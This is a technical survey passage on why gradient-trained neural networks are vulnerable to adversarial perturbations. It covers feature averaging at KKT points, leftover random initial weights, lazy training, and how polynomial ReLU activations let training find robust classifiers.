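Size may still affect how fragile a trained network is. Yang and colleagues used standard training on MNIST for two convolutional networks, one with two convolutional layers and one with four. Both fitted the training set perfectly. Under attack, the smaller network was right on 59.8% of test images and the larger on 86.0%.

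## Why gradient descent can prefer a non-robust network

Lack of size can't explain why standard training returned a fragile network on CIFAR-10, so the cause may be how training selects among the networks that fit the data. For a homogeneous network, gradient flow ends at a KKT point of the margin problem, which favours small weights. Theorists have proved that for some datasets every KKT point is fragile, even though a robust network is easy to construct.

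### A hundred orthogonal points

Small weights and robustness conflict even more sharply when each neuron averages over a whole class. Take 100 mutually orthogonal points in 10,000 dimensions, each at distance 100 from the origin, with fifty labeled $+1$ and fifty labeled $-1$. Any two points are about 141 apart, so no classifier can have a robust radius above 71 at every point.

One way to fit these points is an averaging network, with two neurons and no biases:

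$$f_{\text{avg}}(x)=\sigma(w_+^\top x)-\sigma(w_-^\top x),\qquad w_\pm=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{y_i=\pm1}x_i.$$

Up to scale, each weight vector is the average of the points in one class. Another way is a thresholded network, with one neuron per point:

$$f_{\text{thr}}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{100}y_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{2\,x_j^\top x}{10{,}000}-1\right).$$

Each point produces a weighted sum of 2 in its own neuron and 0 in all the others. The bias of $-1$ sets the threshold halfway between these values. Both networks give every point a margin of exactly 1.

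Let $u=\sum_i y_ix_i$, which has length 1,000. An attacker can fool the averaging network by moving a positive point in the direction opposite to $u$. Moving it a distance $s$ lowers $w_+^\top x$ from 1 by $0.05s$ and raises $w_-^\top x$ from 0 by the same amount, so the output becomes $1-0.1s$. This reaches zero at $s=10$, and no shorter perturbation can bring it to zero. For a negative point, the attacker moves along $u$ instead, so a single vector, with its sign chosen by the label, fools the network on all 100 points.

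This attack fails on the thresholded network. Moving an input by a distance $s$ changes each neuron's weighted sum by at most $0.02s$. If $s$ is below 50, the change is less than 1, so the point's own neuron stays on and the other 99 stay off.

Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged, so a fair comparison of the networks' weights uses the scaling that minimizes each neuron's contribution to $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$. That minimum is the absolute value of the neuron's outgoing weight times the norm of its incoming weights and bias. The table also includes a network with one neuron per point but no thresholds.

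| Network | Shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero | Half the squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| One averaging neuron per class, no biases | 10 | 0.14 |
| One neuron per point, no biases | 14 | 1.0 |
| One neuron per point, with thresholds | 50 | 100 |

The robust network's measure of parameter size is about 700 times the averaging network's, and almost all of it comes from the biases that set the thresholds. Because the inputs have length 100, a weight vector of norm 0.02 can produce a weighted sum of 2. Cancelling half of that sum takes a bias of size 1, which is 50 times the norm of the weight vector.

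A KKT point need not be the global optimum, but in this example the global optimum is no more robust. The outputs of a neuron with incoming weights $w$ and no bias sum to at most $707\|w\|$ over the fifty positive points. The positive neurons must together supply at least 50, so they add at least $50/707\approx0.071$ to the objective. The same holds for the negative class, so the objective is at least 0.14. The averaging network meets this bound exactly. Allowing biases could lower the optimum by at most about 0.25%.

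### Nearly orthogonal training data

Vardi and colleagues proved that this conflict is general for data of this kind. Take $n$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$, and let $\kappa$ be the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between any two of them. If $\kappa$ is at most $d/2$, a thresholded network with one neuron per example resists every perturbation up to $\sqrt d/8$. But suppose also that

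$$n\ \le\ \frac{d+1}{3(\kappa+1)}$$

and that each class makes up at least a share $c$ of the data. Then for every KKT point, there is a vector $z$ in the direction of $\sum_i y_ix_i$, with length at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2n)}$, that flips every training example. The attacker subtracts $z$ from positive examples and adds it to negative ones.

The width of the network does not matter. For exactly orthogonal inputs, $n$ can be as large as about $d/3$. The perturbation then has constant length, while the thresholded network is robust to perturbations of length of order $\sqrt d$. For inputs drawn at random from the sphere, the theorem allows up to about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, and with that many the perturbation has length roughly $d^{1/4}$.

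The proof relies on a consequence of the stationarity condition. At a KKT point, the same coefficients determine a neuron's weights and its bias:

$$w_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=\sum_i c_{ij},\qquad c_{ij}=\lambda_i y_i v_j\sigma'_{ij}.$$

This rules out large thresholds. In the thresholded network above, each neuron has a coefficient of 0.0002 on its own point, so stationarity would require a bias of 0.0002, but the neuron's bias is $-1$.

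Suppose we move a positive example against $u=\sum_i y_ix_i$. In a neuron with a positive outgoing weight, each coefficient $c_{ij}$ is zero or has the sign of $y_i$. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the neuron's weight vector has a positive component along $u$, so its weighted sum falls. In a neuron with a negative outgoing weight, the signs are reversed and the sum rises.

A neuron that is switched off does not affect the output until this rise brings its weighted sum above zero. But without a large threshold, that sum cannot be far below zero at a training example. In the worked example, at any KKT point, a step of length 0.1 along $u$ is enough to bring every opposing neuron to its threshold. With a longer step, all of them respond together. Their combined response has to be substantial, because the same neurons give the negative examples their margin of 1. Vardi and colleagues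 also show that every example has a margin of exactly 1, so no example has a larger margin to protect it.

With the constants from the proof, a perturbation of length 40 takes the output at every positive point in the worked example from 1 to $-1$ or below, and a perturbation half as long brings it to zero. The robust radius of any KKT point on these data is therefore at most about 20, compared with 50 for the thresholded network. The paper's last bound on the length of $z$ is much looser, at 509. This is longer than the distance between the points, so the bound is informative only for larger datasets.

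The theorem implies that training can make a network fragile even when it starts out robust. Multiplying all the weights of the thresholded network by 2.2 lowers the total exponential loss below 1. The margin theorem then applies, and gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point, which must be fragile. During training, each point slightly raises its own neuron's bias and increases the neuron's response to that point much faster. The threshold therefore shrinks relative to the response, and the network gradually loses its robustness. This may take an extremely long time, but it means that a bad starting point isn't the only cause of the failure in this setting.

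The limit on the number of examples is severe. At CIFAR-10's dimension of 3,072, random inputs satisfy it only up to about eight examples. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that the limit can be relaxed considerably, and they tested this with networks of 1,000 neurons on random inputs with random labels. The inputs had between 100 and 1,000 dimensions, and the number of examples ranged from $\sqrt d$ to $d^{1.5}$, which is about 31,600 at the highest dimension.

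In every setting, a single vector much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the network's prediction on all the examples whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, with as many examples as dimensions, barely changed the length of this vector. But training continued until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, with the learning rate raised steadily to get there, so the experiment is better evidence for the conjecture about the limit of training than for what happens in an ordinary training run.

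### Clustered data and new inputs

With random labels, a network can't learn anything that applies to new inputs, and robustness matters on new inputs as well as around training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to new inputs and to training sets with more examples than dimensions. The data consist of $k$ clusters, each with a centre of length $\sqrt d$ and a single label. An input is a cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in each coordinate. The centres have to be nearly orthogonal, but examples within a cluster can be close together.

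They proved three results for this distribution, each with high probability and for large enough $d$:

- A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster classifies new inputs correctly and withstands perturbations up to $\sqrt d/8$.
- If the training set has at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, every KKT point also classifies nearly all new inputs correctly.
- If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, every KKT point is fragile on nearly all new inputs, and the perturbation has length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

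The network's accuracy and its fragility have the same cause. At a KKT point, the neurons with positive outgoing weights, taken together, have components of similar size along the centres of all the positive clusters, and those with negative outgoing weights have the same property for the negative clusters. The network therefore classifies new inputs from every cluster accurately. But it also responds to all $k$ cluster directions at once, even though only one is relevant to a given input. Its output at a typical input is of order 1, and a step of length $s$ along the label-weighted sum of the centres changes that output by order $s\sqrt{k/d}$.

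The same sum of centres defines a linear classifier that separates the data. Frei and colleagues describe this classifier as the intuition for their proof. Near each input, a ReLU network could ignore the irrelevant clusters, but a network at a KKT point is as sensitive to them as the linear classifier is.

The adversarial vector doesn't depend on the input or the network. This matches two properties of adversarial examples in practice. Attackers can find universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images, and a perturbation made for one network often transfers to another. This qualitative agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that universal perturbations of image classifiers come from averaging over clusters.

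This setting also comes close to isolating the training method as the cause. The network can be arbitrarily wide, so lack of size is not the problem. Frei and colleagues compare the KKT points with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, with $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, this classifier is accurate on new inputs and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. It uses the same training set and needs almost no computation, so neither too little data nor intractable computation can explain why gradient flow fails.

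The assumptions are demanding, however. The proof requires

$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i^\top\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\ \le\ \frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10},$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the centres. With exactly orthogonal centres and $\sigma=1$, ten clusters need about 50 million dimensions. With $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 are enough for nine clusters. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, and the effect may well occur outside them. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for far more clusters, including data that no linear classifier can separate.

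### How neurons come to average

The KKT analysis describes the end of training but not how the network gets there. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent step by step on similar data, with exactly orthogonal centres and $\sigma=1$. They fixed the outgoing weights, half positive and half negative, and trained only the first layer from very small random weights. They proved that after a finite number of steps, every positive neuron's weight vector is close to

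$$\lambda\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda$ is a number that all the neurons share. The negative neurons have the corresponding sum over the negative clusters, and all the biases are small. This is the averaging network of the worked example, with cluster centres in place of points. Its clean accuracy is nearly perfect, but perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ reduce its accuracy to nearly zero. A thresholded network withstands $\sqrt d/3$ on the same data.

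Two lemmas explain why no neuron specialises in one cluster. The starting weights are so small that the first update outweighs them. The first lemma shows that after this update, every positive neuron is active on every positive training example, and every negative neuron is active on every negative example. Neurons of the same sign then receive the same updates from their own class.

In their second lemma, Li, Pan and colleagues prove that the margins of any two training examples stay close together throughout the period they analyse. Each example's contribution to a neuron's update is proportional to the slope of the logistic loss at that example, which becomes smaller as the example's margin grows. If the network begins to fit one cluster better than another, the better-fitted cluster contributes less to the next updates and the other catches up. The components along the different centres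 therefore stay nearly equal. Clusters in the same class share a label, so the loss doesn't reward a neuron for responding to only one of them.

This result partly answers the objection that gradient flow reaches a KKT point only in the limit, because averaging appears after on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size. It also settles, for these data, a conjecture by Min and Vidal that training converges to an averaging network. Its other assumptions are even stronger than those of Frei and colleagues. The dimension must be at least of order $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters, ignoring the constant. Li, Pan and colleagues say they chose such conditions to simplify the calculations and that weaker ones may suffice.

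Their simulations support this. They trained a network with five neurons per class on 1,000 examples from ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, and after 100 steps each neuron pointed almost equally towards all five centres in its class. They then varied the settings one at a time:

- Raising the number of examples to 50,000 did not stop the averaging.
- Averaging persisted when they halved or doubled the ratio of signal to noise.
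- It also persisted when the lengths of the centres varied by a factor of more than two.
- It did depend on a small learning rate and small initial weights.

The experiments also included centres that were not quite orthogonal, but only up to a cosine of 0.009. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, so this is a weak test of the orthogonality assumption.

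Larger initial weights would not necessarily make the network robust. Frei and colleagues' theorem holds for any starting point from which gradient flow reaches a low enough loss, so it also covers networks whose neurons do not all average in the same way. In the table above, replacing the averaging neurons with one neuron per point raises the robust radius only from 10 to 14, and the rest of the improvement comes from the thresholds. The more general problem is that the network responds to many irrelevant features at every input, and averaging within single neurons is one form of it.

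### Averaging in image classifiers

Li, Pan and colleagues looked for averaging in image data by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They took an 18-layer convolutional network (ResNet-18) already trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network. They treated the average internal representation of each original class as a cluster centre. After they trained the new layers on the two merged labels, the neurons for each label pointed about equally towards all five of its class centres.

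The ResNet-18 in this test had already learned from CIFAR-10, which may be why its representations form ten clusters. A second test avoided this problem by using representations from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. These also formed roughly orthogonal clusters by class, and a two-layer network trained on them with the merged labels again averaged the classes.

Both tests concern the last layers of a system whose earlier layers have already organised the images. They show that averaging can happen there. But a small change to the pixels can alter the internal representation in complicated ways, and neither test measures how much of the fragility to pixel changes comes from averaging. Li, Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence from ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained on all ten classes withstood attacks on the two-group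 task better than networks trained on the two groups alone. The theory predicts this, although the ten-class labels also contain more information.

The size of the predicted effect is another limitation. Ignoring constants, the thresholded network is more robust than a KKT point by a factor of $\sqrt k$, which is about 3 for ten clusters. The theorem for orthogonal training points allows at most 1,024 points in 3,072 dimensions, which gives a factor of 32. If the robust radius of a trained image classifier is a hundredth of what is possible, these theorems can explain only part of the gap, unless the conjectures about larger datasets and more clusters are correct.

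Theorists have also found this preference on data that isn't clustered. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) modeled each image as a set of patches, a few with strong robust features and many with weak fragile ones, and proved that standard training mainly learns the fragile features. But the features in this model are orthogonal too, so the main doubt about realism remains.

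### Deeper networks, finite training and other optimisers

The fragility theorems above all concern shallow networks. The margin theorem also covers deeper homogeneous networks, but knowing that training ends at a KKT point is useful only if one can work out what the KKT points look like. The proofs depend on the fact that, in a two-layer network, each neuron's weights are a combination of training inputs. In a deeper network, the later layers combine internal representations that change during training. Vardi and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open question.

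Some evidence supports extending the KKT description to practical networks. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the stationarity condition in an attack that infers which examples were in a network's training set, and reports that the attack works on architectures outside the scope of the margin theorem. This suggests that the weights of such networks are approximately a combination of gradients from their training examples, as stationarity requires. It doesn't show that the networks are fragile for the reason the two-layer theorems give.

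Gradient descent can also be very slow to reach a robust network. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with two neurons and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$ on a line with opposite labels. These data are far outside the conditions of the fragility theorems, and training converges to the most robust network possible, with its decision boundary at 0. But from almost every starting point with a low enough loss, gradient descent approaches this limit only at the rate $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Halving the remaining distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million.

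A theorem about the limit may therefore have little bearing on a network after an ordinary training run, whether the limit is robust or fragile. This weakens the results of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues as accounts of practical training more than it weakens the feature-averaging analysis, which covers a finite number of steps. But that analysis assumes small initial weights, which the KKT results don't, so none of these theorems covers both ordinary initial weights and ordinary training times.

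The choice of optimiser also affects which KKT points training can reach. According to Gronich and Vardi, Adam's margin problem measures the weights by the size of the largest one instead of by the Euclidean norm. If the 100 points of the worked example lie on coordinate axes, and each network is scaled to make its largest weight as small as possible, that weight is 0.1 for the averaging network and 1 for the thresholded network. Adam's measure therefore also favours the fragile averaging network, by a factor of 10, compared with about 27 in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the 700 found above for squared norms). The comparison is only suggestive, because Gronich and Vardi's theorem requires smooth networks and the example uses ReLU. It also doesn't show whether some other KKT point of Adam's problem is robust.

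## Weakness left over from random initial weights

Besides the averaging that training builds in, a network can be fragile because of what training leaves unchanged. Training starts from random weights, and networks with random weights are easy to fool. If much of the starting network remains after training, the trained network keeps that fragility.

### Why a random network is fragile

A linear function $f(x)=w^\top x$ in $d$ dimensions has a weight vector $w$ of length close to 1 if each coordinate of $w$ is an independent Gaussian with variance $1/d$. If $x$ has length $\sqrt d$, the output is Gaussian with variance 1. Moving $x$ a distance $s$ along or against $w$ changes the output by about $s$. A perturbation of length 0.67 is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output about half the time. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that is about 1.2% of the length of $x$.

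The output is small because $w$ and $x$ are nearly perpendicular, as two unrelated directions in high dimensions almost always are. Only the small component of $w$ along $x$ affects the output, but an attacker can use all of $w$. This is why the typical distance is $\|x\|/\sqrt d$.

A random two-layer ReLU network behaves in nearly the same way. Let

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x),$$

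where each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and each $w_j$ has the same distribution as $w$ above. About half the neurons are active at $x$, and the gradient is the signed sum of their weight vectors, divided by $\sqrt k$. The output and the length of the gradient both have a typical size of about 0.7. If the gradient stayed constant, the attacker would have to go about as far as for the linear function.

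The gradient changes only when neurons switch on or off. In 3,072 dimensions, a step of length 1 typically changes a neuron's weighted sum by 0.02, while the sum is typically about 1 in size. About 0.6% of neurons are close enough to their thresholds to switch, which changes the gradient by roughly a tenth of its length. So the network is nearly linear over the distance the attacker needs, although it may be far from linear over distances comparable to $\sqrt d$.

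### From shrinking layers to any width

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind. They considered random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most inputs, following the gradient for a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. They proved this by showing that the gradient's norm stays above a fixed constant throughout a ball around the input. Since the output starts small, moving along the gradient must carry it through zero.

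They also trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with every image scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. The theorem predicts distances of this order for random networks, but it doesn't cover trained ones.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for shrinking layers in the two-layer case and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. With ReLU, the proof needs somewhat more neurons than input dimensions, but fewer than exponentially many in the dimension. In the paper's simulations, the step size needed stayed roughly constant as the width and the dimension grew. For ReLU networks, the step can also follow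 $\sum_j a_jw_j$, which doesn't depend on the input, so random networks have universal perturbations too.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed depth, provided that the narrowest layer is wider than some power of the logarithm of the widest. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random network whose depth grows polynomially with $d$ can compute a nearly constant function. Such a network is useless as a classifier, but it gives an attacker no other label to reach.

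The limits on width left open whether exponentially wide networks might be more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that they are not, for almost any activation function. The neurons' weighted sums at $x$ depend only on the components of the weights along $x$. The perpendicular components are still random and independent of those sums, so the gradient is close to a random vector. Montanari and Wu therefore only had to show that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction.

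Two later papers cover convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks, but gave no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a single gradient step finds them at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ when the activation is smooth, which excludes ReLU. Both theorems require the number of input channels to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour image has only three channels, so we can conclude little from either theorem about networks that take images directly as input.

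An untrained network assigns labels arbitrarily, so it is unsurprising that its decision boundary passes close to most inputs. These theorems are relevant to trained networks only if training preserves enough of the random weights.

### Lazy training

A very wide network can fit its data while its weights hardly move. Suppose inputs have length 1 and each coordinate of a first-layer weight vector starts with variance 1, so each vector has length about $\sqrt d$. If training moves each of the $k$ vectors by about $1/\sqrt k$, the tiny individual effects can add up to a constant change in the output. In a network with 784 inputs and 100,000 neurons, a move of $10/\sqrt k$ is only about 0.1% of a vector's length. Theorists call this lazy training and have studied it extensively because a lazy network is nearly linear in its weights, which lets them prove that training succeeds and that the network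 generalises.

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that such networks are still fragile. The random starting weights give the network an input gradient of order $\sqrt d$. Training adds at most a constant to this gradient, apart from a small effect from neurons that switch on or off. The output is at most of constant size, so moving the input a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ along the gradient flips the output's sign.

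The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere. With high probability over the starting weights, every network in the lazy region has a robust error of at least 0.9. No training method that stays in this region can therefore find a robust network, though robust networks may exist outside it. Wang and colleagues point out that this casts doubt on a convergence proof for adversarial training that assumes a robust network exists near the starting point.

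The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$. If that constant is 1, no width qualifies until $d$ reaches about 3 million. But the effect appears in far smaller networks. Wang and colleagues trained lazy networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images of 25 to 784 pixels. The networks were over 99% accurate on clean test images, and the smallest perturbation that flipped their answers shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt d$.

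They then ran adversarial training while keeping each weight vector within a fixed distance of its starting point. For 784 pixels and perturbations of length 0.2, the networks resisted the attack completely when this distance was just above about $25/\sqrt k$, but robust accuracy fell quickly to zero below that. With $k = 1{,}000$ neurons, $25/\sqrt k$ is about 0.8, or 3% of a weight vector's typical length. A modest departure from lazy training was therefore enough for robustness on this easy task, at least when the training set included adversarial examples.

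Leftover initial weights may not be the only source of weakness in lazy networks. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network's output, averaged over random initial weights, depends only on the training data and a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network's outputs on two inputs respond to changes in the weights. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the formula for this average output to compute adversarial perturbations without access to any trained network, and found that they fooled wide networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks. Because the formula averages over the initial weights, this attack must exploit something the networks learned.

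### Directions the data never use

Random weights can also survive when training is not lazy. In a two-layer network, each update to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so after $t$ steps

$$w_j(t)=w_j(0)+\sum_i c_{ij}(t)\,x_i$$

for some coefficients $c_{ij}(t)$. If the inputs all lie in a subspace, the part of $w_j(0)$ perpendicular to it never changes, however far the weights move within the subspace.

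A linear classifier shows how leftover initial weights can reduce robustness. Suppose it is trained on two points, $(1,0,\dots,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0,\dots,0)$ with label $-1$. The most robust classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a robust radius of 1. If the first weight starts at zero and the others have a combined length of 10, gradient descent on the logistic loss with step size 0.1 brings the first weight to 1 after 14 steps, and the robust radius is then 0.1. Bringing the first weight to 10, and the radius to 0.71, takes about 110,000 steps. If the other weights had started with a combined length of 1, the radius would have reached 0.71 after 14 steps.

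Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks in which only the first layer is trained. If $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions are perpendicular to the data and a share $q$ of the neurons is active at an input, the gradient in the perpendicular directions has length at least

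$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,\ell}{2d}}$$

with high probability. When $q$ and $\ell/d$ are constants, this bound doesn't shrink as $d$ grows. Meanwhile, the logistic loss provides almost no further push once an example's margin is moderately large, so the output at the least confident examples stays small. Together these suggest an adversarial perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$.

A large gradient at one point doesn't prove that such a perturbation exists, so Melamed and colleagues separately proved that there is a single direction, perpendicular to the data, along which a long enough step flips the network's answer at any input in the subspace. Unlike the theorems about nearly orthogonal data, this one doesn't limit the number of training examples. But it requires many more perpendicular dimensions than neurons, and with 3,072 dimensions it covers networks of at most eight neurons.

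They also proved that two changes to training reduce the perpendicular gradient. One is to start with smaller weights, since the gradient is proportional to their initial scale. The other is to add an $L_2$ penalty, $\tfrac\lambda2$ times the sum of squared weights, to the loss. At each step of size $\eta$, the penalty multiplies the part of the weights left over from initialization by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001, less than 1% of that part remains after 5,000 steps.

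In an experiment with three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace, smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance from the original images to adversarial examples. This held for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the subspace, but attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected.

### Does the weakness survive longer training?

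Real images do not lie exactly in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but the images also vary slightly in the others, so training updates the weights in those directions slowly. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) describes a related problem that arises when the main directions of variation don't separate the classes. The classifier then has to use the minor ones, where training converges much more slowly, and the classifier falls short of the maximum margin.

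*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) argues that leftover weights are not the main cause of this kind of fragility. At a KKT point, every first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so the part perpendicular to the data must become negligible relative to the rest. The weakness that Melamed and colleagues describe therefore depends on stopping after a finite time and starting with fairly large weights.

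Their alternative explanation is that each cluster of data is shifted slightly out of the main subspace. The weights at a KKT point then include these shifts, and an attacker can exploit them no matter how long training lasts. In simulations with shifted clusters, smaller initial weights or an $L_2$ penalty made the networks only slightly more robust.

Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST images, and found that wider borders made trained networks easier to fool. The border is the same in every image, so it carries no information about the digit. The result fits the idea that unused dimensions cause fragility, but doesn't show that leftover random weights are the reason. Their convolutional network applies the same filters to the border as to the digit, so an attacker who changes the border could also be exploiting learned filters.

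### Leftover weights and averaging compared

Averaging can explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, but leftover initial weights cannot. The harmful direction depends on each network's random initialization, so a second network's leftover weights point in an unrelated direction. The same perturbation should therefore change the second network's output only about $1/\sqrt d$ times as much.

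Longer training, smaller initial weights and an $L_2$ penalty all reduce the influence of the starting weights, but they conflict with efforts to prevent averaging. Li, Pan and colleagues assume very small initial weights in their proof of averaging, longer training brings the network closer to a KKT point, and an $L_2$ penalty favours the small weights of an averaging network. On data like the hundred orthogonal points, removing the leftover weakness would still leave a network that an attacker can fool by moving an input along the averaged directions.

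## When ordinary gradient descent does find a robust network

The theorems on averaging apply to ReLU networks trained with two labels. On the same kind of clustered data, ordinary gradient descent can find a robust network without adversarial examples in the training set if the network uses a different activation or the labels are more detailed. These results are the strongest evidence that fragility depends on the combination of data, architecture and labels, and isn't inherent in gradient descent.

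### A different activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study $k$ clusters whose centres have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, so that any two centres are $\sqrt2$ apart. An input is a centre plus Gaussian noise of total length about $\alpha$. Apart from the scale, Frei and colleagues used nearly the same data to show that ReLU networks are fragile to perturbations of order $1/\sqrt k$. Min and Vidal replace the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU:

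$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\sigma(w_j^\top x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p=1$ this is a ReLU network without biases. For an input of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies each neuron's ReLU output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weight vector. With $p=3$, this factor is 1 for a neuron that points straight at the input and 1/4 for a neuron at 60 degrees to it. An averaging neuron doesn't point straight at any centre, so a larger $p$ weakens its response to all of them.

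The table shows how this changes the weights for the hundred orthogonal points of the earlier example, scaled to length 1. It compares networks that have no biases and give every point a margin of exactly 1.

| Activation | Network | Half the squared weight norm | Shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One averaging neuron per class | 14 | 0.10 |
| ReLU | One neuron per point | 100 | 0.14 |
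| pReLU, $p=3$ | One averaging neuron per class | 707 | 0.10 |
| pReLU, $p=3$ | One neuron per point | 100 | 0.71 |

For a class of $m$ points, an averaging neuron contributes $m^{p/2}$ to the weight measure, while separate neurons contribute $m$. Averaging therefore needs smaller weights than separate neurons when $p$ is below 2, and larger weights when $p$ is above 2. The pReLU network is still homogeneous of order 2, so the margin theorem applies and the objective still favours small weights. With $p=3$, though, the robust network has the smaller weights.

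It is also as robust as any classifier of these points can be, because 0.71 is half the distance between two of them. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves the corresponding limit for noisy clusters. Adding the same noise to a positive and a negative centre gives two inputs $\sqrt2$ apart, and an attacker can make them identical by moving each one $\sqrt2/2$ towards the other. If the classes have the same number of clusters, every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least one half at this radius. A classifier that picks the nearest centre withstands almost any smaller perturbation when the dimension is high or the noise is small.

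### How neurons align with single centres

The 2024 paper proved that a pReLU network with one neuron per centre is robust, but only conjectured that gradient flow would find it. The conjecture came from an analysis of early training, when the weights are still tiny and the neurons mainly change direction. In the simplest case, the training examples are the centres themselves. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight then turns towards

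$$\sum_{i}y_i\,p\,\cos^{p-1}(\mu_i,w)\,\mu_i,$$

where the sum covers the centres $\mu_i$ that activate the neuron. With $p=1$, all of these centres have equal weight. With $p=3$, a centre's weight grows with the square of its cosine, so centres that are already close to the neuron's direction have more influence.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the neuron's cosines with two positive centres. The formula implies that

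$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac ab=p\,\big(a^{p-2}-b^{p-2}\big).$$

Suppose $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$. With $p=1$ the right-hand side is $-5$, so the ratio falls towards 1 and the neuron ends up averaging the two centres. With $p=3$ it is $+0.3$, so the ratio grows and the neuron turns towards the nearer centre. With $p=2$ the ratio doesn't change. The analysis of training thus gives the same threshold, $p=2$, as the comparison of weights.

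Min and Vidal (2025) turned this into a convergence proof for every $p>2$. After the neurons align with the centres, their weights grow until the network's output at each centre is close to the label. When the noise is small, the trained network withstands perturbations up to nearly $\sqrt2/2$ on almost all new inputs.

The proof has demanding conditions. It uses the squared loss instead of the logistic loss and requires initial weights of order $\alpha^{8k}$, which is $10^{-80}$ for ten clusters and $\alpha=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. It also requires each cluster to have a neuron that points clearly towards it at the start. Random weights don't satisfy this, because in 1,000 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given centre.

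Min and Vidal's simulations suggest that training can succeed without these conditions. In one, the 5,000 examples came from ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, and the initial weights were random, on a scale of $10^{-7}$. Gradient descent still reached the robust network within 600 steps. As the theory predicts, it took longer than when Min and Vidal first nudged each neuron towards a cluster centre.

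### Same functions, different results

In another experiment, Min and Vidal (2025) trained several models on data from twenty clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with the tanh activation and a linear classifier did not become robust. A pReLU network with $p=3$ came close to the best possible robustness. So adding layers or changing the activation does not guarantee robustness.

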